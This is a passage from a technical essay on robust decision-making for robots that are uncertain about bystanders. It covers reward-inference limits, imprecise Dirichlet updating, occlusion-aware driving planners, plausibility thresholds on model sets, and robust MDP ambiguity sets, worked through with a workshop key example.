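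The other half of their argument is a conjecture that a sensible account of a person's goals and biases is more complex than these. A full account would have to specify, for example, why irrelevant numbers shift what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. People also disagree about what counts as irrational, so the account must include choices that the behaviour does not determine. This half is weaker, because human behaviour is complex, and even a very complex sensible account could be the shortest way to generate it. But the argument from minus signs still holds, and it is enough to show that simplicity cannot be used to distinguish a goal from its opposite.

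An uncertainty set built on behaviour and simplicity alone would therefore contain the opposite of every goal in it. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a theorem that if any bounded reward function might be the true one, then every policy the agent could follow has, under some reward function, a regret at least half the largest possible. So minimax regret is of little use for choosing a policy with such a set.

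### Assumptions that break the tie

Armstrong and Mindermann propose adding "normative assumptions", judgements about what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational. People often agree about what others want, which on this argument is possible only because they share assumptions that they did not get from observation. In the door example, requiring λ to be positive is enough to exclude the bystander who prefers the right door. In the workshop example, the designer could allow only a few planners, such as one that searches everywhere and one that searches only the office.

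One response is to name particular biases and infer their strength along with the goals. Armstrong and Mindermann describe work by Owain Evans and colleagues that does this for short-sighted planning and for a kind of discounting that makes people change their minds as a reward gets closer. Another response is to learn the planner from data, either starting from a noisily rational planner or using tasks where the rewards are known. Rohin Shah and colleagues tried this in 2019. According to *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022), they concluded that learning biases without prior knowledge is difficult.

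A third approach is to examine how the person reaches a decision. In an example from Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice is playing poker against Bob and calls, which means she matches his bet. She may want to win his money and think, based on the cards, that she probably will. Or she may want to flatter him by losing and think, based on his confidence, that his hand is better. These goals are opposites, but calling fits both. An observer who could see whether she reasoned from the cards or from Bob's manner would know which goal she had, provided they could tell what each part of her reasoning represented. With a real person, an observer would more likely watch other games, such as one in which Alice knew Bob's hand, but inferring her goal from those games also requires assumptions about her rationality.

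### How accurate the human model has to be

Any assumed model of human behaviour will be somewhat wrong, so it matters how much a small error in the model can affect the inferred reward. Hong and colleagues studied a learner that assumes such a model and picks the reward parameters that make the observed actions most likely. They measured the model's error by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they become more different.

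Their first theorem covers problems with continuous actions. Take any dataset, any assumed model of the human, and any permitted divergence from that model, however small. There is a possible human who stays within that divergence in every state and whose most likely actions are the ones in the data, but for whom the squared error in the inferred parameters is more than half the largest possible. The error can be arbitrarily large if the parameters can range widely enough. The proof constructs this human by changing the probabilities at exactly the observed actions and almost nowhere else. A real person's behaviour is unlikely to change so abruptly at exactly the actions that were recorded.

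The second theorem excludes such cases by assuming strong log-concavity. Roughly, this means that if raising a reward parameter makes an action less attractive, raising it further never makes that action attractive again. Then the expected squared error in the parameters is at most

(2/m) × the average divergence between the true and assumed models,

where m measures how strongly the condition holds. The average covers the states the person actually visits, under their true reward. Halving the divergence halves this limit.

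Hong and colleagues checked the relation in small grid worlds and in a spacecraft-landing game, using simulated biases and data from ten human players. The error in the inferred reward fell steadily as the assumed model approached the players' behaviour. In these simple tests, the learner inferred a single number, such as the position of the landing pad. The theorem also assumes that only one parameter setting fits the data best, so it does not resolve the problem Armstrong and Mindermann raised.

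The formula is also hard to use for choosing the size of an uncertainty set. A designer would need to know m and the divergence, and the upper bounds on the divergence that Hong and colleagues derive for particular biases can be very loose. When a person has mistaken beliefs about how the world works, the divergence is at most 2·A·R/(1 − γ)² times the error in those beliefs, where A is the number of actions and R is the largest reward. With four actions, R = 1 and γ = 0.99, the multiplier is 80,000. Hong and colleagues also describe a simple navigation task in which log-concavity fails, and warn that someone who relies on the theorem there could get a disastrously wrong answer without knowing it.

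### What mistakes can reveal

If the human model is right, irrational behaviour can be more informative about goals than rational behaviour. A perfectly rational bystander goes left every day whether the left door is better by 0.1 or by 10. A bystander who follows the noisy-choice model with λ = 1 goes left 52% of the time if the difference is 0.1 and almost always if it is 10, so an observer who knows λ can work out how much better the left door is from how often the bystander chooses it.

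Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, tested how irrationality affects reward inference, using simulated people in small random environments. They varied the type and strength of the bias and calculated how much probability an ideal observer would give to the true reward. Seven of the eight biases, at some strength and given enough data, made the reward easier to infer than perfect rationality did. The exception was a model of how people weigh gains against losses.

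In a driving simulation with four possible reward functions, drivers who planned seven steps ahead behaved similarly under all four, so the observer learned almost nothing about which one they had. Drivers who planned three steps ahead sometimes left the road to overtake if their reward function gave enough weight to speed, and watching them gave the observer about half the information needed to identify it.

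These gains depend on knowing the bias. When Chan and colleagues' observer treated biased people as noisily rational, it could do worse than if it had kept its initial beliefs. For instance, a short-sighted person may walk to a small reward because they do not see the larger one beyond it, and the observer concludes that the small reward is nearly as good as the larger one. This is consistent with Hong and colleagues' second theorem, since mistaking one kind of bias for another can produce a large divergence. An observer that assumed the right kind of bias but the wrong strength often still did much better than one that assumed noisy choice.

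This affects which bystander models the designer should add first. Widening the range of λ adds people who make more or fewer random errors, but not people who are systematically short-sighted or who never look at hooks. The worker who looks only in the office would never find a key on the hook, while a careless version of the worker who looks everywhere would find it on most days. A robot that planned only for the careless worker would underestimate the harm of using the hook.

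## Representing doubt about whether anyone is there

A robot can learn goals and rationality from records of behaviour only after someone has turned up, but in an empty workshop it has to decide what to do with the key before then. Under the worst-case rule, nothing changes if we represent this doubt in the obvious way, by adding "nobody comes" to the uncertainty set beside the worker models.

### Why listing "nobody" has no effect

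No action causes a loss in Model A, so every action scores at least as well under A as under any other model. Adding A to the set therefore never lowers an action's worst score. With {A, B}, the robot plans exactly as it would with B alone, as though the worker were certain to come.

Minimax regret takes some account of the possibility that nobody comes, because using the hook would then waste a point. But it gives that possibility a fixed weight. Suppose a courtesy takes c points from the robot and spares the worker a loss of L. The largest regret is L − c for skipping the courtesy, if the worker comes, and c for performing it, if nobody does, so the robot performs it when L exceeds 2c. An agent that thought the worker 50% likely to come would use the same threshold, and no evidence about arrivals can change the threshold under minimax regret.

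The designer can fix this by putting probabilities of presence in the set. A credal set is a set of probability distributions that together represent one state of belief. If the only doubt is whether a type-B worker comes, each distribution is a single number p, and the credal set is an interval, such as 0.05 to 0.2. The robot compares actions by their lowest expected score over that interval. Keeping the key has an expected score of 10 − 8p, which is lowest at the highest p in the interval, called the upper probability. The hook always has an expected score of 9, so the robot keeps the key only if the upper probability is below 0.125.

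Listing A and B as separate models is equivalent to using the interval from 0 to 1, because the expected score changes linearly with p and its minimum is therefore always at one end of the interval. If the interval contains only one number, the result is the ordinary average.

### Learning from empty shifts

The designer can get a narrower interval by counting arrivals. The statistician Peter Walley proposed a method for this, the imprecise Dirichlet model, in 1996. *The Imprecise Dirichlet Model* (Bernard, 2006) describes it in detail.

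In an ordinary Bayesian estimate, the designer starts with a guess t for the chance of an arrival and a number s, which is how many shifts of evidence the guess is worth. After n shifts with k arrivals, the estimate is (k + st)/(n + s). Walley's model fixes s and lets t take every value between 0 and 1, so the estimate covers the interval from

k/(n + s) to (k + s)/(n + s).

This is equivalent to adding s imaginary shifts to the data, all empty for the lower bound and all with an arrival for the upper bound. The interval runs from 0 to 1 before any observation and is half as wide after s observed shifts.

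With s = 2 and no arrivals, the upper probability is exactly 0.125 after 14 shifts and falls below that value after 15, to 2/17, or about 0.118. The robot keeps the key from then on. In general, it keeps the key once n exceeds 8k + 7s, so with s = 2, one arrival raises the number of shifts needed from 15 to 23.

The width of the interval also distinguishes ignorance from knowledge. Bernard points out that a single symmetric prior gives an arrival a probability of one half both before any data and after 100 arrivals in 200 shifts. Walley's model with s = 2 gives an interval of 0 to 1 before any data and 0.495 to 0.505 after the 200 shifts.

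The count treats all shifts as interchangeable. Fifteen empty night shifts are weak evidence about Monday morning, so a designer who expects a weekly pattern needs to keep a separate count for each kind of shift, starting each one from complete ignorance.

### Choosing the caution parameter

Bernard suggests setting s to 1 or 2. At s = 1, the ends of the interval match the limits that a standard non-Bayesian method gives for the next observation. As s approaches 0, the model learns too quickly, and a single empty shift brings the upper probability close to zero. As s grows without limit, Bernard notes, the model never learns anything. The set then contains every possible prior, including some that put almost all their probability on workers coming on nearly every shift. Some of these priors will still predict an arrival after any number of empty shifts.

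Troffaes, Walter and Kelly (2013), in *A robust Bayesian approach to modelling epistemic uncertainty in common-cause failure models*, found s = 2 too low for events that have never occurred. Their example was a system with four backup components and 36 recorded failures, none of which involved three components at once. They started with an upper probability of 1.5% for a three-component failure. With s = 2, updating on the record lowered this to about 0.08%, which they thought far too confident. With s = 10, it fell to 0.33%.

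They recommend asking an expert how many uneventful observations should halve the upper probability, and using that number as s. A designer who answers "ten" would need 71 empty shifts before the robot kept the key. If records from similar workshops justify starting with an upper probability of 0.5 instead of 1, the upper probability after n empty shifts becomes 5/(n + 10), and 31 shifts are enough.

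### Several types of bystander

The model can also cover several types at once. Suppose a type-B worker came in 4 of 20 shifts, nobody came in the other 16, and types C and D never appeared. With s = 2, the two imaginary shifts can be assigned to any type, so the upper probability is 6/22 for B and 2/22 for each of C and D. The lowest expected scores are 7.8 for keeping the key, 8.3 for the hook and 5.3 for the office.

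The robot therefore uses the hook. Model D no longer decides the outcome, because it can account for at most two imaginary shifts out of 22. C and D share those two shifts. If the designer stored their upper probabilities separately and added them, the hook would be penalized for a combined probability of 4/22, which no distribution in the set allows.

However, the robot must be able to tell the types apart. Types B and C both find a key that is in the office. If the four visitors could all have been type C, the hook's lowest expected score falls to 6.8 and the robot keeps the key.

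Unlike many single priors, Walley's model gives the same answer however many types of visitor the designer lists. After 20 empty shifts, a common prior that adds one imaginary observation to each category gives an arrival a probability of 1/22, or about 0.05, if the designer lists one type of visitor, and 9/30, or 0.3, if the designer lists nine. Walley's model gives an upper probability of 2/22 in both cases. Coolen and Augustin's *Learning from multinomial data* offers an alternative that makes no assumption about how many types exist.

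### When the robot can overlook someone

So far the robot has recorded every arrival correctly. A real robot may look into a room and miss the person in it. Suppose it notices a person who is present with probability 0.3 per look, never sees anyone who isn't there, and starts with an upper probability of 0.5. After m empty looks, the upper probability is

0.5 × 0.7ᵐ / (0.5 × 0.7ᵐ + 0.5).

This probability is 0.144 after five looks and 0.105 after six, so the robot needs six looks before it keeps the key. With a starting value of 0.9 it would need 12, and with 0.99 it would need 19. With a starting value of 1, no number of looks would be enough.

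The formula assumes that each look is an independent chance to notice someone. If a person who is present has a 20% chance of standing behind a cabinet, where the robot cannot see them from the door, the upper probability cannot fall below 0.2/1.2, or about 0.167, unless the robot looks from somewhere else.

The imprecise Dirichlet model also fails when the robot can overlook people. *Limits of Learning from Imperfect Observations under Prior Ignorance* (Piatti, Zaffalon and Trojani, 2005) proves that if the robot has even a tiny chance of missing an arrival, the upper probability of an arrival stays at 1 whatever the robot records. This happens because some priors in the set put so much probability on a worker coming every shift that, under them, each empty record is most likely an oversight.

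Only the most extreme priors cause the problem. In one example from Piatti and colleagues, with 35 observations and a 20% error rate, the estimate appears to level off at about 0.34 and climbs to 1 only when t is above 0.99999. Excluding those priors restores learning, but they note that the designer can no longer claim to have started from ignorance. A robot with imperfect sensors has to start with some limit on the probability that someone is present.

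*Interpretable Goal Recognition in the Presence of Occluded Factors for Autonomous Vehicles* (2021) gives hidden vehicles a low prior probability because a higher one could make a car drive too cautiously. This mixes a preference about how cautiously to drive into the estimate of whether a vehicle is there. It would be better to base the prior on records of how often hidden areas turn out to be occupied, since those records stay valid when the preference changes.

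### How many people

If the robot adds up people's losses, the total for three workers who need the key is three times the loss for one. Alamdari and colleagues' formulation leaves the number of people open, but a worst-case rule with a summed penalty needs an upper limit on that number. Without a limit, the possible loss is unbounded for keeping the key and for any other action that could harm even one type of bystander.

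Data alone cannot supply the limit. Troffaes and colleagues show this for the rate at which components fail, and the same formula works for people per shift. If M people came in T shifts, the upper estimate is

(M + uv)/(T + u),

where v is the highest average the designer considered possible at the start and u plays the role of s. If v has no limit, neither does the estimate, however long the record. With u = 2 and v = 1, the robot needs 15 empty shifts before it keeps the key, as before. With v = 4, it needs 63.

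The designer can often use physical facts, such as how many people hold a pass to the building, to limit how many people might be present. The designer could instead count only the largest individual loss, which makes the number of people irrelevant, but then the robot takes no more care to protect fifty people than one.

### Hidden traffic

The same doubt arises for self-driving cars at every blind corner, and engineers have developed detailed methods for handling it. Most of these methods assume that someone is there instead of estimating the probability.

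Orzechowski, Meyer and Lauer (2018), in *Tackling Occlusions & Limited Sensor Range with Set-based Safety Verification*, use a map to find each place where the edge of the car's view crosses a lane that could bring traffic into the car's path. They assume one vehicle at each of these places, with its position, direction and speed anywhere within stated intervals, and calculate all the space it could occupy over the next few seconds. The car may follow a path only if it could carry out a fail-safe manoeuvre, such as stopping, without entering that space. The number of hidden vehicles doesn't matter, because the method forbids any collision instead of adding up losses.

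The guarantee depends on what hidden drivers are assumed to do. Orzechowski and colleagues assume that these drivers stay within 110% of the speed limit, accelerate by at most 10 m/s², never reverse, and give way where they should. They also assume that the car detects everything in view up to 50 metres away. Some such assumptions are essential, because a car that pulls out of a side road is always unsafe if a hidden vehicle may be going fast enough, as Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) point out in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*.

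In one simulation, a container blocked the view at a T-junction. A car that ignored hidden traffic braked too late to avoid a collision unless the other driver reacted. A car using the set-based method stopped in time. When the road was empty, this second car still slowed from 9 m/s to about 2.4 m/s before it could see far enough to continue.

Slowing down at every blind junction makes more sense than always returning a key, because a collision is so much worse than a delay. If a collision were a million times worse than a delay, then under Walley's model with s = 2 the car would have to encounter about two million empty junctions before it could keep its speed.

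Later methods let the car drive less cautiously while still accounting for anyone who might be hidden. Koschi and Althoff (2021) use the structure of the road and traffic rules to rule out more hidden positions and movements. Other methods use a memory of what the car has already seen. A stretch of road that was empty a moment ago can hold a vehicle only if one has had time to reach it. Memory also protects people who were visible earlier. *BeyondSight* (Papais, 2026) gives an example in which a road user passed behind another vehicle. One driving system stopped tracking them and planned a path across their route, while a system that kept tracking them left more room.

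Zhang and Fisac (2021), in *Safe Occlusion-aware Autonomous Driving via Game-Theoretic Active Perception*, argue that methods like Koschi and Althoff's are still too cautious, because they make the car avoid everywhere a hidden vehicle could go without accounting for what the car will see on the way. Their planner treats the hidden vehicle as a pursuer and checks that the car could escape whenever the pursuer came into view. A car behind a slow lorry can edge out to look, provided it has time to pull back. The planner does this for only one hidden vehicle at a time and avoids everywhere the others could go.

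The planner in *Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst* (Nyberg, Gautier and Tumova, 2026) considers only paths that leave a safe response if somebody appears, and chooses the one that works best if nobody does. The paper simulates a car approaching the crest of a hill, where its view shrinks from 50 metres to 15. A planner that ignored hidden traffic could not stop for a stationary vehicle beyond the crest. Adding a safety check prevented the collision but made the car brake hard even when the road was empty. The paper's planner slowed down earlier and needed no emergency braking. Good planning can make the slowdown smoother but cannot remove it, because with 15 metres of view, the simulated car's braking power and reaction time limit it to about 11 m/s, below its target of 15 m/s.

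Jia, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Learning A Unified Risk Map for Autonomous Driving in Partially Observable Environments*, instead train a network to predict where hidden traffic is likely to be dangerous. On 100 recorded scenes, their planner's minimum time to collision averaged 7.7 seconds, compared with 4.4 for a simplified set-based planner and 3.6 for one that ignored hidden traffic. But the network comes with no guarantee. Every test scene also contained a hidden road user who interacted with the car, so the results don't show how much either method slows the car when nobody is there.

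The workshop robot could also use Zhang and Fisac's idea. Suppose it needs 12 seconds to put the key back on the hook, and a worker needs 20 seconds to walk from the door to the hook. The robot can keep the key while it watches the door and return it if anyone enters, without estimating how likely that is. This stops working if the robot leaves the room or could take more than 8 seconds to notice someone at the door.

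## Keeping the models that pass a plausibility threshold

The workshop robot plans as carefully for the 5% chance that the supervisor comes as for the 30% chance that the worker looks everywhere. A designer who finds this excessive can set a plausibility threshold, which is a cut-off on each model's likelihood or posterior weight, and drop the models below it before applying the worst-case rule. A model's likelihood is the probability it gave to what the robot has observed. Its posterior weight is its prior weight multiplied by its likelihood, rescaled so that all the models' weights add up to 1.

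### Cutting by posterior weight

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, describe an agent that ranks its models by posterior weight, w₁ ≥ w₂ ≥ …, and adds them to the uncertainty set from the top until

w₁ + w₂ + … + wₖ > β.

It then follows the policy with the highest worst-case expected reward over those k models. An agent with β = 0.95 ignores at most the least likely 5% of its beliefs. We call this the share rule.

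Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, compare each model with the ones ranked above it. Their relative-weight rule keeps the nth model if

wₙ ≥ α(w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ).

They veto an action if any model in the set gives it too high a probability of causing harm.

Before the robot has observed anything, workshop models A, B, C and D have weights of 0.50, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.05. Dividing each model's weight by the combined weight of that model and those ranked above it gives 0.30/0.80 = 0.375 for B, 0.15/0.95 ≈ 0.16 for C and 0.05 for D. The table shows three settings of each rule that happen to give the same sets.

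| β (share rule) | α (relative-weight rule) | Models kept | Worst-case choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.2 | A, B | hook |
| 0.90 | 0.1 | A, B, C | return |
| 0.95 | 0.04 | A, B, C, D | keep |

At β = 0.95 the robot keeps the supervisor's model, because A, B and C add up to exactly 0.95 and the rule requires more than that.

Both rules give a finite set even if the list of models is infinite. Under the relative-weight rule, each extra model raises the running total by a factor of at least 1/(1 − α), and the total cannot exceed 1. If the leading model has weight 0.5 and α is 0.0025, the set holds at most 277 models.

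### Cutting by likelihood

Epstein and Schneider (2007), in *Learning Under Ambiguity*, ignore how probable a model was at the start. They study investors who hold several theories about how the data arise, each with its own prior. Their likelihood rule has two steps:

1. Keep a theory if its likelihood is at least c times that of the best theory.
2. Update the prior of each surviving theory by Bayes' rule.

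The result is a credal set of updated beliefs. If each theory is a single definite model, as in the workshop, only the first step matters. That step then matches a standard likelihood-ratio test, in which c ≈ 0.15 corresponds to the usual 5% significance level for one unknown number.

Before the robot observes anything, all four workshop models have the same likelihood, so the rule keeps them all. Suppose the robot then sees that the supervisor's parking space is empty. The space is empty on one in ten of the days when the supervisor comes and on every day when the supervisor doesn't. Model D has a likelihood of 0.1, compared with 1 for the rest, so the rule drops D at c = 0.15 and keeps it at c = 0.05.

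Epstein and Schneider retest every theory on the whole record after each observation, so a discarded theory can return. Suppose the robot next hears the supervisor's radio, a sound that is 20 times as likely if the supervisor is coming. Model D's likelihood is now twice that of the others, so D returns to the set. A robot that had deleted D after seeing the parking space could not recover it. Kovach (2015), in *Ambiguity and Partial Bayesian Updating*, calls this a primacy effect, in which early evidence counts for more only because it came first.

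Kovach's general version, partial Bayesian updating, lets the threshold depend on what the agent has observed. A threshold of 0 keeps every prior, and a threshold of 1 keeps only those that gave the observation the highest probability. In one example, an investor consults three experts and then learns that the economy will not grow. The experts had given this probabilities of 5/12, 10/12 and 11/12. A threshold of 1 keeps only the third expert, although the second was nearly as accurate. A threshold of 0.5 keeps the second and third. An agent might use a lower threshold for information from an unreliable source, such as a camera in poor light.

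Epstein and Schneider also allow for influences that change too unpredictably for anyone to learn. In their example, an observer draws one ball from each of a series of urns, each holding five balls. One ball has the same colour in every urn. A different person chooses the other four each time and must include at least one black and one white. If 60% of the draws are black, the fixed ball may be black, but it may also be white if three of the other four balls were black in every urn. Without a threshold, the observer would have to keep both possibilities forever. Any positive c eventually rules out a white fixed ball, because that theory requires the same extreme mixture in every urn.

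A bystander's goal may be like the fixed ball, and their hurry or mood on a given day may be like the other four. A robot could then learn the goal but would still need to plan for a range of moods.

### A guarantee that the truth stays in the set

If the true model is on the list, the designer can choose α so that the model will probably never leave the set. Let p be the true model's prior weight and δ the acceptable probability of failure. Bengio and colleagues prove that if α < δp, the true model has a probability of at least 1 − δ of passing the relative-weight rule at every time step. The observations need not be independent. The proof tracks 1/w, where w is the true model's current posterior weight.

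1. After an observation z, Bayes' rule changes 1/w to Σ wⱼPⱼ(z) / (w·P\*(z)), where Pⱼ(z) is the probability of z under model j and P\*(z) is its probability under the true model.
2. The true model produces z with probability P\*(z), so P\*(z) cancels when we average over all possible observations. The probabilities in each model add up to 1, as do the weights, so the average is at most 1/w. In other words, 1/w never rises on average.
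3. Ville's inequality, a result from 1939, states that a non-negative quantity that never rises on average has at most a δ chance of ever reaching 1/δ times its starting value. For the same reason, a gambler in a fair game has at most a 1 in 20 chance of turning £1 into £20.
4. Since 1/w starts at 1/p, there is at most a δ chance that w ever falls to δp. Otherwise w always stays above α. The running total in the relative-weight rule is never more than 1, so the true model passes.

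Suppose the supervisor really is coming. Model D has a prior weight of 0.05, so with δ = 0.05 the designer needs an α below 0.0025. D then leaves the set only if its odds fall from 1:19 to below 1:399. For that to happen, the other models would have to assign the observations about 21 times the probability that D does. The empty parking space favours them by a factor of only 10, so D stays in the set.

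The same argument covers the other two rules. The share rule drops D only if the other models hold more than β of the weight, so a β above 0.9975 gives D the same protection. For the likelihood rule, Ville's inequality applies separately to each of the three other models, so the chance of ever dropping the true model is at most 3c. Keeping this bound to 5% requires a c of about 0.017. The usual significance level, c ≈ 0.15, guarantees only that the true model has at least a 55% chance of never being dropped.

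Nobody knows the true model's prior weight in advance, because nobody knows which model is true. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021), which uses the relative-weight rule for an agent that imitates a person, advises estimating this weight and setting α a few orders of magnitude below it. In practice, the designer has to choose the least likely bystander that the robot must still protect. If that bystander has a prior weight of one in a million, α would have to be below 0.00000005.

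The guarantee covers only the true model, so false models may remain in the set. If two models predict the same observations, as models B and C do while the key is in the office, the ratio of their weights never changes. Bengio and colleagues list the resulting overcaution as an open problem, since some theories may fit any amount of data and still classify harmless actions as harmful. They also note that the set is much harder to compute than the posterior weights alone.

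### Dividing a model into versions

How finely the designer divides the models can determine which bystanders the robot protects. Suppose the designer replaces model B with ten versions that search the room in different orders, each with a weight of 0.03. There is still a 30% chance that a worker who looks everywhere will come, and the losses are the same.

Before the split, the share rule with β = 0.69 keeps A and B, and the robot uses the hook. After the split, A, C and D are the three most probable models and have a combined probability of 0.70, so the rule keeps them and drops every version of B. The robot then keeps the key. At β = 0.80, the set would include four of B's ten versions, and which four would depend on how the computer breaks ties. The relative-weight rule has the same problem, since at α = 0.05 it keeps all four models before the split but only A, C and D after it.

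The two rules can also keep very different numbers of models. Given 1,000 equally likely models, the share rule with β = 0.90 keeps 901, while the relative-weight rule with α = 0.1 keeps ten. Splitting a model also affects the retention guarantee. If one of the ten versions of B is true, the designer needs an α below 0.0015 for the guarantee to cover it, compared with 0.015 for the undivided model.

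Copies make no difference to the likelihood rule, because a copy has the same likelihood as the original. But the rule can drop the correct model when another model overfits the record. Suppose a worker comes to each shift with probability 1/2, independently of the other shifts, and the robot has recorded ten shifts. The correct model gives the recorded sequence a probability of 1 in 1,024. If another model gives that sequence a probability of 1, the rule drops the correct model at any c above about 0.001. The other two rules can avoid this if the overfitted model has a tiny prior weight.

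*SafeCommit* (2026), which describes a method for certifying when software agents may safely act, suggests a way to prevent the splitting problem. The method merges two possible worlds whenever exactly the same actions are safe in both. In the workshop, the designer would add up the weights of all models with the same losses before applying the threshold, which would restore B's weight to 0.30.

The designer should still store the versions separately, because they may predict different observations. The groups also depend on which actions are available. If the hook broke, workers B and C would suffer the same losses under each remaining action, so the two models would form one group with a weight of 0.45.

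### Unlikely models with large losses

All three rules select models without regard to how much harm they predict, so a robot that plans for the worst case over the remaining set can be less cautious than one that averages over all the models. Suppose the supervisor would lose 40 instead of 8 if the key were within public reach. With β = 0.75, the set is still {A, B}, and the robot uses the hook, which scores 9 under both models. A robot that averages over all four models scores the hook at 9 − 8 × 0.15 − 40 × 0.05 = 5.8 and keeping the key at 6.4, so it keeps the key and protects the supervisor.

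For each action, Bengio and colleagues instead select the model with the highest product of its posterior weight and the probability of harm it assigns to that action. They prove that if the observations are independent draws from the same distribution and no two models are identical, the selected model's probability of harm will eventually be at least as high as the true probability. They do not say how many observations this takes.

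Without those assumptions, they prove a weaker limit. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true probability of harm never exceeds the highest product divided by δp. For the hook, the worker who looks only in the office gives the highest product, 0.15. If the supervisor's model is true and δ = 0.05, the limit is 0.15/0.0025 = 60, which is useless because a probability cannot exceed 1.

A designer can instead use a stricter setting for actions that could do more damage. *SafeCommit* similarly warns that a threshold suited to reversible file edits should not automatically apply to financial transactions.

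### Events that have never happened

So far the designer has had to think of every bystander in advance. Cohen and Hutter prove that a sufficiently pessimistic agent can avoid some kinds of harm that nobody has listed. Their agent can ask a mentor, such as a person, to choose an action for it. For any event E that has never happened, such as somebody being locked out of the cupboard, the probability that an action the agent chose itself ever causes E for the first time approaches 0 as β approaches 1.

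The proof pairs the true model with a pessimistic twin. The twin makes the same predictions until E happens, after which it predicts a reward of zero forever. As long as E has not happened, the two models fit the record equally well, so the twin's weight stays at a fixed fraction q of the true model's weight. If β is high enough, the twin is in the set, and any action that would cause E has a worst-case value of zero. The agent then either finds a better action or asks the mentor. By the same kind of argument as in the retention guarantee, the probability of failure is at most

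(1 − β)/(q·p),

where p is again the true model's prior weight. If p = 0.01 and q = 0.001, keeping the probability of failure below 5% requires a β of at least 0.9999995. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor act first for a while, so that the true model gains weight. If its weight reached 0.5, a β of 0.999975 would be enough.

The theorem needs several assumptions:

- The true model must be on the list.
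- The list must contain every model that a computer could run within some limit on time and memory, and checking whether E has happened must fit within a related limit. This ensures that the twin is on the list.
- Every reward the agent actually receives must be above some positive minimum, so that the twin's prediction of zero is worse than anything the agent has experienced.

A list this long makes the calculation intractable, as Cohen and Hutter acknowledge. A short list written by hand, like the one for the workshop, contains no twins, so the theorem does not apply to it. The theorem also protects only against first occurrences, so if a worker has already been locked out once, it does not stop the robot from locking a worker out again. Because the agent does not distinguish good events from bad ones, it may also avoid being the first to do something useful.

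Despite this caution, the agent in the long run earns at least as much reward as the mentor would, and the probability that it asks for help falls to zero. It can also outperform the mentor. In one example, the mentor tosses a coin to choose between an action worth 1 and an action worth 0.5, and the agent learns to choose the better action more than half the time. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026) proves a similar result for an agent that hands control to a mentor when it judges that optimising would be risky. The agent's optimising policy does not trigger any given simple event before a mentor does, and its average shortfall compared with the best mentor tends to zero. A version that a computer could run is left to future work.

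### When discarding priors makes an agent less cautious

Heyen (2014), in *Learning under Ambiguity*, objects that Epstein and Schneider's rule can turn a cautious decision-maker into an ambiguity-loving one, which prefers unknown odds to known ones. Heyen's example uses urns, but the same numbers work for arrivals at the workshop.

Suppose a worker comes on either one shift in three or two shifts in three. The robot doesn't know which, so its credal set contains every possible prior over the two patterns. It sets c = 0.8 and then observes one empty shift. The prior that puts all its weight on the quieter pattern assigned this a probability of 2/3, the highest of any prior. The rule therefore keeps only the priors that assigned the empty shift a probability of at least 0.8 × 2/3 ≈ 0.53. The prior that puts equal weight on both patterns assigned it 0.5, so the rule discards that prior, along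 with every prior that puts more weight on the busier pattern.

The surviving priors gave the busier pattern a probability of at most 0.4, which Bayes' rule lowers to 0.25. The highest probability of an arrival on the next shift is then

0.25 × 2/3 + 0.75 × 1/3 ≈ 0.417.

A robot that started with the even prior and averaged instead of using the worst case would estimate the probability at 0.444 after the empty shift. If performing a courtesy means losing 3.4 points but spares an arriving worker a loss of 8, the averaging robot performs it and the cautious robot does not. Before the empty shift, the cautious robot was more careful, with an upper probability of 0.667 compared with 0.5.

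In this example, a single empty shift causes the reversal only if c is above 0.75, but a longer run of empty shifts can cause it at any c above 0.5. More generally, Heyen proves that for any positive c, there is an urn, a set of priors and a series of draws that produce the same reversal, although a lower c may require an urn with more balls of unknown colour. In a later version of the argument, *Ambiguity aversion under maximum likelihood updating* (Heyen, 2017) attributes the reversal to the selection of extreme priors, not to inconsistent planning over time.

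Heyen proposes two repairs. One is to name some essential priors that the rule may never discard, and to keep any other prior whose likelihood is at least c times that of the least plausible essential prior. If the even prior is essential, the robot keeps every prior that gave the empty shift a probability of at least 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. The upper probability of an arrival is then 0.556, safely above the averaging robot's estimate.

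Heyen prefers the other repair, which excludes the most extreme priors from the start and discards none later. Suppose the robot's initial probability for the busier pattern ranges from 0.05 to 0.95. The upper probability of an arrival falls from 0.635 after one empty shift to 0.339 after ten, close to the one-in-three chance under the quieter pattern. The robot still learns, and it is always at least as cautious as one that starts with the even prior. However, the designer has to justify the limit of 0.95, because with a limit of 0.999 the upper probability after ten empty shifts would still be about 0.50.

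## Drawing a region around an estimated model of behaviour

A plausibility threshold works on a list of separate models. Often the designer is instead unsure about a number, such as how often a worker puts away a borrowed key, and every value near the estimate is a candidate. The designer can then plan against every value within some distance of the estimate. That distance is the radius of the set.

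Robust MDPs apply this idea to transition probabilities. The result is an ambiguity set, which is an uncertainty set whose members are probability distributions.

### How a bystander enters the transition probabilities

If someone else is acting in the same place, their behaviour is already part of the robot's transition probabilities. Suppose they choose action b in state s with probability π(b | s). The robot's action a then leads to state s′ with probability

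P(s′ | s, a) = Σ π(b | s) · P(s′ | s, a, b),

where the sum runs over the other person's actions. Uncertainty about π therefore becomes uncertainty about P.

For example, a robot lends a worker the cupboard key each morning. At the end of the shift, the worker either leaves it in the lock or hangs it on a loose hook, and 40% of the time it falls off the hook into a tray. If the worker uses the hook with probability q, the key ends up on the hook with probability 0.6q, in the tray with probability 0.4q and in the lock with probability 1 − q. As q goes from 0 to 1, these three probabilities trace a line segment.

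The usual ambiguity set is much larger. It takes an estimated distribution p̄ and includes every distribution p whose L1 distance from it, Σ|pᵢ − p̄ᵢ|, is at most a radius ψ. If q is 0.5, the estimate is 0.3 for the hook, 0.2 for the tray and 0.5 for the lock. With ψ = 0.4, this L1 ball allows 0.2 of the probability to move from any outcome to any other, so it includes a distribution in which the key never reaches the tray. If only the worker's behaviour can change, the same radius keeps q between 0.3 and 0.7, and the key reaches the tray at least 12% of the time. The ball's other distributions are possible only if the hook itself changes.

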